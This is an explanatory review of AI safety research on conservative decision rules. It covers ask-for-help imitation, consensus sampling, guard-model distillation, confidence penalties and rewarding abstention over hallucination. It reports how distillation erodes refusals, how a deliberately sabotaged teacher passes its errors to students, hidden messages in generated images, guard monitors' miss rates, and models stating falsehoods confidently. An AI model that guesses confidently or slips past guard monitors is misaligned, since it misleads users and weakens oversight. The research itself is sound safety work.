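A language model makes a decision at every token, so even slight disagreement would cause frequent interruptions. If the imitator asks for help with probability 1% at each token, it finishes only 37% of 100-token answers without asking. At 10%, it finishes about one in 38,000.

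### Conditions that are hard to meet

All these guarantees require the correct model to be on the list. Suppose the demonstrator never takes C but every model on the list gives it at least a 1% probability. The imitator then takes C in at least 1% of decisions, and it may rarely ask for help, because it responds to disagreement between the models and can't detect an error they all share. The 2022 paper acknowledges that including the correct model is infeasible in many settings. It suggests that a close approximation of the demonstrator might be enough but doesn't prove it. The developer also has to set $\alpha$ well below the correct model's prior weight without knowing which model is correct.

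The method also needs a demonstrator who can respond in time. A travel agent can answer a question the next day, but a driver may have to take the wheel within a second. Another limitation is that the imitator aims only to match the demonstrator. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which introduced the cautious agent that inspired this method, gives this as a reason to prefer an agent that pursues reward, since such an agent might do much better than some of its mentors. That argument is informal except in a toy case.

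Tracking the weights of so many models exactly also takes too much computation. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues called how to approximate them in practice an open question. A small ensemble of neural networks could stand in for the plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation of the data. Several networks trained on the same recordings could easily all miss the same explanation.

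### Practical relatives

Other recent methods also act only when it is clearly safe, but replace the parts that are hard to compute. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses no Bayesian weights. Its agent asks a mentor for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. The paper proves that both the number of questions and the total shortfall from the mentor's performance grow more slowly than the number of steps, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

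This approach works only if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. It also requires many questions when situations differ in many ways. For situations described by $n$ numbers, the bound on the number of questions over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for $n=1$ and 530,000 for $n=10$. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026), a survey, still lists when to consult the expert as an open research problem.

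*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a pessimistic estimate of harm to decide whether to block an action, whereas the imitator takes the lowest probability of the action itself. The estimate comes from the theory of the world with the highest product of weight and harm probability, which favors theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. If a theory with weight 0.9 predicts harm with probability 0.001 and one with weight 0.1 predicts it with probability 0.4, the system uses 0.4. Unlike the imitator, this method needs information about what counts as harm. The true theory must again be among the candidates.

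Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar rule to a handful of finished models:

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all of them. Here $s$ is the number of models that the developer assumes to be safe.
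4. If the answer fails, try again, up to $R$ times in total, then abstain.

With $s=1$ and $R=1$, consensus sampling from the three models in the table above would give A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and no answer with probability 0.2, the same as the imitator. In general, its chance of giving a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. If two of three models each write a harmful answer once in a million times and the third always does, choosing a model at random gives a harmful answer a third of the time, while consensus sampling with $s=2$ and $R=4$ gives one at most four times in a million.

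In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a message in every picture. Consensus sampling never returned any of these pictures. It abstained on 37% of prompts with $R=1$ and on none with $R=4$. The test was easy because the other two sources were the same model and so agreed completely. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models identified as unsafe for a particular task.

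Separately trained language models may agree very little on the exact wording of a long answer, in which case the sampler would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when the possible answers are tightly constrained. The simplest case is a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a message is harmful.

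## Distilling safety judgements into a smaller model

Guard models are classifiers that judge whether each prompt or answer is harmful and should be blocked. Most open guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and take seconds per message on an ordinary processor, so developers have a strong incentive to distil them into smaller models. A guard model's two kinds of error differ in cost. A miss lets a harmful request through, while a false alarm blocks a harmless one (over-refusal). Ordinary distillation treats both errors alike and also passes on the teacher's mistakes.

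### What a student inherits

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, sound and text to measure what distillation transfers. They compared each student with two controls, one trained on the same data without a teacher and one trained with a dummy teacher that gave every answer the same probability. They counted how often each model gave the same answer as the real teacher, separately for cases the teacher got right and wrong. Where distillation made a student clearly more like its teacher, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers.

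The effect was largest for a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The student's agreement with the teacher's errors rose by up to 10 percentage points over the best control, while its agreement with the teacher's correct answers rose by just over 2. Even with these gains, the student almost certainly still agrees with the teacher more often when the teacher is right.

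Mason-Williams and colleagues explain the transfer of errors through the gradient of the loss. The usual distillation loss gives weight $\alpha$ to matching the teacher and $1-\alpha$ to matching the true labels. For a wrong answer $k$, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for $k$ is

$$p_k^{\text{student}}-\alpha\,p_k^{\text{teacher}}.$$

Training pushes the student's probability up when this is negative and down when it is positive, so it settles at $\alpha$ times the teacher's probability. Suppose a teacher gives a harmful message an 80% probability of being harmless. With $\alpha=0.9$, the student settles at 72% and still misclassifies the message. With $\alpha=0.5$, it settles at 40% and classifies the message correctly. In a yes-or-no task with a cut-off of one half, giving the correct labels at least half the weight is always enough to override the teacher's errors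 on the training examples.

An experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues fits this account. They trained a teacher model to write "tha" instead of "the", distilled it into students, and counted both spellings on clean text.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Independent control | 106 | 665 |
| Student, $\alpha=0.1$ | 106 | 676 |
| Student, $\alpha=0.5$ | 199 | 583 |
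| Student, $\alpha=0.9$ | 436 | 344 |

The gradient explains why students copy errors, but it doesn't show that they copy errors more readily than correct answers. Independent models already agree on most of the correct answers, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. In the Shakespeare task, the independent control matched the teacher on 75% of characters. That figure is consistent with matching on 90% of the characters the teacher got right and 56% of those the teacher got wrong. If those were the rates, a student that closed a little under a quarter of each gap to full agreement would gain about 2 points on correct answers and 10 on errors, as in the experiment.

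So the reported asymmetry may arise even if the student has no special tendency to copy errors. It is still a problem for safety, because the labels would have taught the student most of the correct answers anyway, and much of what the teacher adds is its mistakes. In the image and sound experiments, the control with the dummy teacher often had the best accuracy.

A more accurate teacher can also pass on more errors. Some of the image teachers had almost memorized their training data, so their outputs nearly matched the labels, and agreement on their errors rose by only about 0.2 points. Training the teachers on randomly altered images raised their test accuracy from about 61% to 64%, but it also increased the gain in agreement on errors to about 12 points.

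### How distillation weakens refusals

A chat model that refuses harmful requests also makes a safety judgement, and distillation can damage that judgement. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three chat models refuse more reliably across languages. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 safety-test prompts in ten languages, and fine-tuned the three student models to reproduce them. On a separate set of 3,150 harmful requests, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The table gives the students' rates of unsafe answers.

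| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Over repeated runs, the rise was statistically significant for the other two models but not for Llama. Larger models from the same three families also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points, so small size doesn't explain the result.

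Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the teacher's more elaborate answers. A language model classified 57% of the answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject at some length. When the students trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's rate rose by 7 points instead of 17. The smaller dataset presumably also meant less training, which may explain part of the improvement.

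The length of the boundary answers might also matter. If the loss averages over words, as is common, a careful 200-word explanation counts ten times as much as a 20-word refusal, even though failing to refuse is the worse error.

The students' accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 4 to 9 points, whichever set of answers they learned from. That result doesn't show whether they also began to refuse harmless requests, although training on thousands of short refusals could easily have that effect.

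Refusals can weaken even when the training data have nothing to do with safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three larger chat models into smaller "students" from the same families, using about 11,000 harmless instructions. They trained the students with and without the chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The table shows how often students trained with the template complied with harmful requests from two test collections. Every test used the template.

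| Student and test | Before | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Both | Fine-tuning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 26.6% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 41.3% | 38.1% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 16.9% | 13.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 40.0% | – | 41.7% |
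| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 29.4% | – | 31.9% |

Reverse KL did somewhat less damage than forward KL in every row, but neither direction preserved the original refusals, and combining them did not either. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions caused similar damage, so most of the damage probably comes from further training on harmless data rather than from the teacher.

Training without the template reduced safety much less. When tested with the template, Gemma's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench under forward KL rose only to 19.2%, though the student's answers to ordinary instructions also improved far less. Budathoki and colleagues suggest training without the template and deploying with it. However, when they tested the same students without the template, Gemma's rate was 41.0%, up from 19.9% before distillation, and the rates for Llama and Qwen rose by 15 and 13 points.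 Training without the template seems to confine much of the damage to inputs that lack it, which a deployed chat model would rarely receive.

A cost ratio in the training objective would not have prevented these losses. If the data contain no harmful requests, no misses occur during training, so multiplying the penalty for a miss by 99 has no effect.

### Correcting the teacher's labels

Guard distillation has the opposite difficulty. The data contain plenty of harmful prompts but often no reliable labels to correct the teacher's, so the student learns from the teacher's mistakes as well. da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. The labels cover seven categories of harm, and prompts that fall into none of them count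 as safe. The students ranged from a simple word-count model to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters.

This design treats the two kinds of error unequally in two places, the first of which is the labels. Llama Guard, the teacher, often overlooked personal information, so the researchers marked all 1,711 prompts from a dataset of invented personal records as sensitive. Two other datasets contain only harmful prompts. When the teacher had called one of these safe, the researchers took a harm category from a smaller guard model or, failing that, from the dataset's own labels, and dropped the prompt if neither gave one. This relabelled about 150 prompts as harmful and removed 90. The corrections fix only the teacher's misses and leave its false alarms in place.

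The loss also sets the relative cost of errors. For the neural students, it weights each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. Self-harm has roughly 1,300 examples in the whole corpus, which gives a weight of about 8.6. Like other kinds of rebalancing, this sets a cost ratio, here 8.6 to 1, based on how rare the category is and not on how harmful it is.

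The researchers tested the guards on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, with labels that didn't come from the teacher.

| Guard | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 26.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (student) | 29.2% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters (student) | 22.9% | 10.3% |

The best guard depends on how common harmful requests are and on the cost ratio, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If 1% of requests are harmful and the ratio is below about 5, using none of these guards has the lowest expected cost, because there are so many more harmless requests to block by mistake. The Qwen student is best at ratios from about 5 to 35, the teacher from 35 to 156, and DistilBERT above 156. If 10% of requests are harmful, DistilBERT becomes the best choice at a ratio of 14.

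These limits are rough because, with 600 harmless prompts, the 95% ranges for the false-alarm rates of the Qwen student (2.3–5.3%) and the teacher (3.2–6.5%) overlap. Many of the prompts also superficially resemble harmful requests, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary traffic, which would favor the more cautious guards.

The students were weakest in the same categories as the teacher, such as harmful advice and non-violent crime. They could have inherited the teacher's errors, but da Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect that the category definitions are the cause. Comparing how often the students and an independently trained control miss the same prompts as the teacher would help separate the two explanations.

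### Distilling only on harmless examples

The harm from a miss also depends on the chat model behind the guard. If that model would refuse a harmful request anyway, missing the request does little harm. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall, the share of harmful requests a guard catches, on the requests that the chat model would answer. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught only 24% of those harmful requests.

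Fine-tuning on more harmful examples raised recall sharply, but the guard also learned to distrust harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Karne's remedy included a distillation term that applies only to harmless examples, with the guard's earlier self as the teacher. The loss has the general form

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(p_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{n_0}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=\text{safe}}D\bigl(p_i^{\text{old}},p_i\bigr),$$

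where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss over all $n$ examples, $n_0$ is the number of harmless ones, $p_i$ and $p_i^{\text{old}}$ are the new and the original guard's scores, and $D$ measures how far a score has moved. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the guard holds on to its old judgements of harmless text.

The penalty $D$ need not favor either direction, because the asymmetry comes from leaving it off the harmful examples. Suppose the old guard gave a harmful request a 20% probability of being harmful. If distillation applied there too, with forward KL and the same weight as the label, the score that minimizes the loss would be 60%, halfway between the old guard's 20% and the label's 100%. That is only slightly above a cut-off of 50%, and a threshold above 60% would miss the request. On harmless text the old guard was usually right, so copying it does much less harm.

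The table compares three versions of the guard. Karne reset each version's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the same pool of ordinary prompts.

| | Original guard | Fine-tuned, no distillation term | Fine-tuned, with term and extra harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on harmful requests the chat model answers | 24% | 89% | 88% |
| Average recall on 24 other test sets | 44% | 55% | 52% |
| False alarms, other ordinary prompts | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
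| False alarms, harmless prompts with alarming words | 0.4% | 9.4% | 4.8% |

The last version kept almost all the gain in recall and halved the false alarms on prompts with alarming words. The false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts hardly changed, so the benefit depends on how often users write prompts with alarming words. A guard for a programming forum would benefit more than one for a recipe site. The distillation term may not account for all of the improvement, because this version also trained on 450 more harmless requests containing alarming words, each in three wordings. Karne did not report the term's effect separately in this comparison.

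Karne tried the obvious alternative remedy of adding 1,350 harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark to the fine-tuned guard's training data, but it worked badly. False positives on harmless prompts with alarming words fell by only a percentage point, to 8.3%, while average recall on the 24 other test sets dropped from 55% to 44%. The added prompts resemble harmful requests in style, and the guard apparently learned to treat that style as a sign of safety. A developer who adds examples to reduce over-refusal should therefore check again how many harmful requests the guard misses, using requests unlike those in the training set.

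The same method, with the sides reversed, might protect the chat models that lost their refusals. While distilling on harmless instructions, a developer could add some harmful requests and penalize the student for moving away from its original answers only on those requests. Where the original student refused reliably, this would preserve the refusals that training on harmless data erodes. Budathoki and colleagues did not test this.

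### Penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence

A guard can send doubtful cases to a person or a larger model instead of deciding every case itself, provided that its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) build unequal costs into this confidence. They fine-tuned UniGuard, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, on 1,000 cases, each written in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. The guard learns how confident to be from its own judgements of the same case in other formats, without a larger guard as its teacher.

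Let $c$ be the probability that the guard gives to its chosen answer, and $r$ the average probability that it gives to the correct label for the other versions of the case. Training adds the penalty

$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r-\delta_+)^2+\lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c-\delta_-)^2,$$

where $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ are small margins within which errors are free. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ higher than $\lambda_{\text{under}}$, because an overconfident mistake takes effect immediately, while an underconfident answer only leads to an unnecessary review.

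Apart from the margins, this is asymmetric squared loss, so by itself it would move confidence toward an expectile of $r$. If $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ were four times $\lambda_{\text{under}}$ and $r$ varied normally with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among cases the guard can't tell apart, the confidence that minimizes the loss would be about 5.5 points below the average of $r$.

Pham and colleagues tested the guard on three kinds of input absent from its training data. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. The last two columns show methods that adjust confidence separately. Temperature scaling divides all scores by one fitted number, and Thermometer trains a small model to choose that number.

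| Test set | With the penalty | Without it | Temperature scaling | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (logs of agents' actions) | 7.9 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 9.1 |
| PolicyGuardBench (specified policies) | 10.0 | 38.1 | 20.7 | 12.6 |
| DynaBench (user-defined policies) | 5.9 | 25.4 | 12.3 | 9.0 |

The penalty reduced calibration error by more than two thirds on every test set. The guard could also decide 73–78% of cases without review, up from 34–42%. But the comparison removed both halves of the penalty together, so it doesn't show whether making them unequal helped. Comparing against a version with $\lambda_{\text{over}}=\lambda_{\text{under}}$ would have shown this.

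A more basic limitation is that the penalty treats a wrong pass and a wrong block alike, because $c$ is the confidence in whichever answer the guard chose. If $r$ is 40%, a guard that is 95% sure a harmful message is safe receives the same penalty as one that is 95% sure a harmless message is harmful. UniGuard's penalty therefore discourages overconfidence, but not missed harm in particular. To penalize misses more, the developer could use a larger $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ when the correct label is "unsafe".

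Pham and colleagues report accuracy as F1, which combines recall with the share of blocked messages that are harmful, so the published figures don't show how misses and false alarms each changed. The penalty changed F1 by no more than about 2 points on any test set, as expected from a term that mainly adjusts confidence.

### What a change of threshold could have achieved

A lower threshold catches more harmful messages and blocks more harmless ones, but it does not change their ranking. Training is worth the extra effort only if it improves that ranking or makes the scores more reliable.

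The class weights used by da Cruz Filho and colleagues may do neither. By the weighting formula given earlier, a weight of 8.6 with a threshold of one half is equivalent to no weighting with a threshold of about 10%. In a test on one of the smallest students, removing the weights cut recall from 49% to 26% and false alarms from 17% to 9%. The researchers call the weights the one decisive part of their method, but lowering the unweighted model's threshold would also have raised both figures. They kept every threshold at one half, so the experiment can't show whether the weighted model ranks prompts any better. With a higher threshold, DistilBERT might equally match its teacher's rate of false alarms without missing more.

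Unlike a threshold, which applies to every prompt, a label correction can in principle teach the student to recognize personal information that the teacher overlooked. In a single training run, the corrections raised the small student's recall by only 0.9 points and lowered false alarms by 0.7 points, both well within the noise.

Karne's gain is the clearest example of an improvement that changing a threshold could not provide. The original and fine-tuned guards raised false alarms at the same rate on the same ordinary prompts, yet recall on the requests that mattered rose from 24% to 88%. Karne also lowered the thresholds of four existing guards until they flagged 10% of ordinary prompts. On average, they still missed more than a third of the harmful requests that the chat model refuses in blunt wording but answers in milder wording.

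A new threshold alone cannot produce UniGuard's lower calibration error, but Thermometer achieved most of the reduction without the penalty, with an average error of 10.3 points against UniGuard's 7.9. The extra weight on overconfidence is easier to replace with a threshold change. Instead of training the guard to understate its confidence by five points, a developer can calibrate it as well as possible and send cases to review when its confidence is below 95% rather than 90%.

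## Penalising wrong answers more than abstention

A guard model outputs a score, so a developer can send its doubtful cases to a reviewer. But a chat model has to express doubt in its answer, for example with "I don't know", and the usual training and grading methods give no credit for that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a major reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

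### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ points on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p > 0$. On 1,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that picks dates at random scores about 3 points and gives about 997 wrong answers, while a model that always abstains scores 0. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers favors guessing for the same reason.

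Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" may still rank below an answer with invented facts.

The errors begin earlier, when a model learns to imitate human text under cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear. A model that avoids these errors can't be calibrated in their sense, so teaching a model to abstain means biasing it towards caution.

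### The threshold for answering

The remedy is to make a wrong answer worse than no answer. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. Answering then earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Like the two-class decision threshold, the threshold depends only on a cost ratio. This ratio, $\lambda$, is how much worse a wrong answer is than abstaining, divided by how much better a right answer is than abstaining. The threshold is 50% for $\lambda=1$, 75% for $\lambda=3$ and 90% for $\lambda=9$.

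Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions of existing benchmarks. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm from a wrong answer, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between applications and users.

Stating the penalty isn't enough to make a model abstain if training has taught it to guess. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models that wrong answers carried penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and asked them to maximize their expected score. On 1,273 medical questions, the models never abstained, although they got 6–36% of their answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model with a 6% error rate loses about 5 points per question on average. The penalty had more effect on harder science questions, where GPT-4o abstained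 5% of the time with no stated penalty and 21% of the time with a penalty of 100. On one school mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3's reasoning identified "I don't know" as the safest response, but its final answer was a wrong number.

Newer models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, as the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

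The measure does not reflect how much a model knows, so a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. But differences in the rate matter to users. If two models each answer half the questions correctly, and one answers 59% of the rest wrongly while the other does so for only 4%, then 63% of the first model's answers are correct, compared with 96% of the second's.

### Training with the penalty

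Mohamadi and colleagues' Reinforced Hesitation uses the $+1$, $0$, $-\lambda$ rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With $\lambda=0$, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell to about 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. Accuracy on the puzzles they answered rose from 84% without a penalty to 95% at $\lambda=1$, 97% at $\lambda=2$ and over 99% at $\lambda=10$. At $\lambda=20$, the model abstained on everything.

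In the run with $\lambda=10$, the model abstained on up to 97% of easy puzzles after about 80 of 312 training steps. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model was learning when to answer and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles. Its early answers were probably wrong too often for answering to score better than abstaining, and this changed for easy puzzles as the model improved. Such a recovery isn't guaranteed, because if the model abstains in every response it tries, all of them get zero reward and training has nothing to reinforce. This may have happened at $\lambda=20$.

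They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested it on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| $\lambda$ | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
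| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and less than one point of correct ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of wrong answers but also 19 points of correct ones, or 7.6 correct answers lost for each error avoided. The increase from 5 to 10 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 7.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

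The training penalty doesn't set the threshold exactly. Even when a wrong answer loses 2 points, the model trained with $\lambda=1$ scores slightly higher than the one trained with $\lambda=2$, at 75.1 points per 100 problems against 73.7. Training also sometimes penalised correct answers, because between 10% and 21% of the recorded errors were only differences in notation.

A developer can also retry when the model abstains, but this gives up some of the caution. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues asked the $\lambda=1$ model up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong ones from about 3% to 7%. Retrying therefore added almost four correct answers for each new error, which is worthwhile at a penalty of 1 but not at 10.

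### Letting the user state the required confidence

A fixed $\lambda$ requires a separate model for each level of risk. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training one mathematics model with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the full range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, got a much stronger response. In their method, RLEC, the user states a target $t$, such as 90%, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher than $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$. They attribute an earlier method's failure to the way GRPO, a common algorithm, processes rewards. The model writes several responses to each question, and GRPO subtracts their average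 reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose four of eight responses are right and four are wrong. With a 50% target, the rewards are 1 and −1, each 1 point from their average. With a 90% target, they are 1 and −9, each 5 points from their average. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect.

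RLEC leaves out the division, but questions with high targets then dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. This doesn't change a question's threshold, because all its rewards are multiplied by the same positive number. Mohamadi and colleagues' algorithm already left out the division, so of these two problems, only the dominance of high penalties could help explain their weak result.

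He and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion parameters on eight sets of questions. As the stated accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the average abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target, but its accuracy still fell short at the 90% target.

The larger version, with 30 billion parameters, almost always met its accuracy targets when all the questions were pooled, but not on difficult factual questions. Its accuracy fell below the target by an average of 21 percentage points on AA-Omniscience and 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified, another factual test. When it had to answer every SimpleQA-Verified question, it got 8% right. Answers with that accuracy at every target would fall short by 37.5 points on average, so the answers it gave were hardly more accurate than those it withheld. Always abstaining would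 have scored higher on this test.

### Trained abstention and separate answer selection

A developer can let a model answer every question, without changing how it answers, and show only the answers whose estimated chance of being right is above a threshold. This resembles ex post weighting, since the penalty for wrong answers affects only the choice of threshold.

Mohamadi et al. compared their mathematics models, trained with Reinforced Hesitation, with a model trained to state its confidence, keeping that model's answers only when the stated confidence was above the threshold. The two methods did about equally well at low penalties. At $\lambda=10$, Reinforced Hesitation gave 63% correct and 2.8% wrong answers, while stated confidence gave 43% and 2.6%. Part of this gap may come from rounding. He et al. found that a model trained in the same way to state its confidence used only multiples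 of 10%. The threshold at $\lambda=10$ is about 91%, so it would reject every answer that such a model rated at 90%.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested finer confidence scores on factual questions. They started from Qwen3-14B and compared trained abstention with two ways of selecting its answers:

- The calibrated filter asks the original model whether its own answer is true and converts the result to a probability, using 500 questions with known answers.
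- The learned selector is a copy of the model trained on 8,000 examples to recognize correct answers, then calibrated in the same way.

The table averages results for thresholds of 65% and 85%. A correct answer earns 1 minus the threshold, a wrong one loses the threshold, and an abstention earns zero. For trained abstention, the table shows the best-scoring of four variants.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score per 100 questions | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers | Score per 100 questions |
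|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Trained abstention | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer errors among them. Calibration adjusts the scale of a confidence score but doesn't improve how it ranks the answers. At the 85% threshold, the filter showed two of the 2,000 answers, while the selector showed 21%, of which 89% were correct.

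The comparison with trained abstention is less informative. Those runs used 504 training questions, a quarter as many as the selector, and their results varied so much that none of the planned comparisons between variants was conclusive. The rewards may also have been a poor choice. They equal RLEC's with $b$ fixed at 1, and He and colleagues' model failed to learn different behavior for different targets with that setting. A right answer always earns 1 point more than a wrong one under these rewards, so if every response to a question is an answer rather than an abstention, the training signal is the same at any threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions that the model answered by only 2 percentage points.

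A method calibrated on one kind of question and used on another can do worse than always abstaining. This happened on NQ-Open, where every method scored below zero. Some answers marked wrong were correct but used words that the grading didn't recognize. Correcting the grades in a reviewed sample still left the selector slightly below zero.

### When abstaining is the costly error

A score of zero for abstaining assumes that the user loses nothing by it. But if a nurse asks whether a patient's record lists an allergy to penicillin, and it does, "I don't know" could be dangerous. If abstaining costs $a$, answering is better when

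$$p>\frac{\lambda-a}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=9$, the threshold falls from 90% to 50% if the penalty for abstaining is 4 points, and to zero if it is 9. This penalty is lower when the system can hand the question to a person who can answer in time.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, use a reward that makes abstaining the worst response when the supplied text contains the answer:

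| Supplied text | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | 1 |

When the text is insufficient, the model loses a point for answering, even if it answers correctly from memory, because its task is to rely only on the text. The model must therefore judge whether the text is sufficient. If the text is sufficient with probability $s$, and the model would then answer correctly with probability $q$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $s>2/(3+q)$. This threshold rises only from 50% for a model that always reads sufficient text correctly to 67% for one that never does, so doubt about the answer itself makes little difference.

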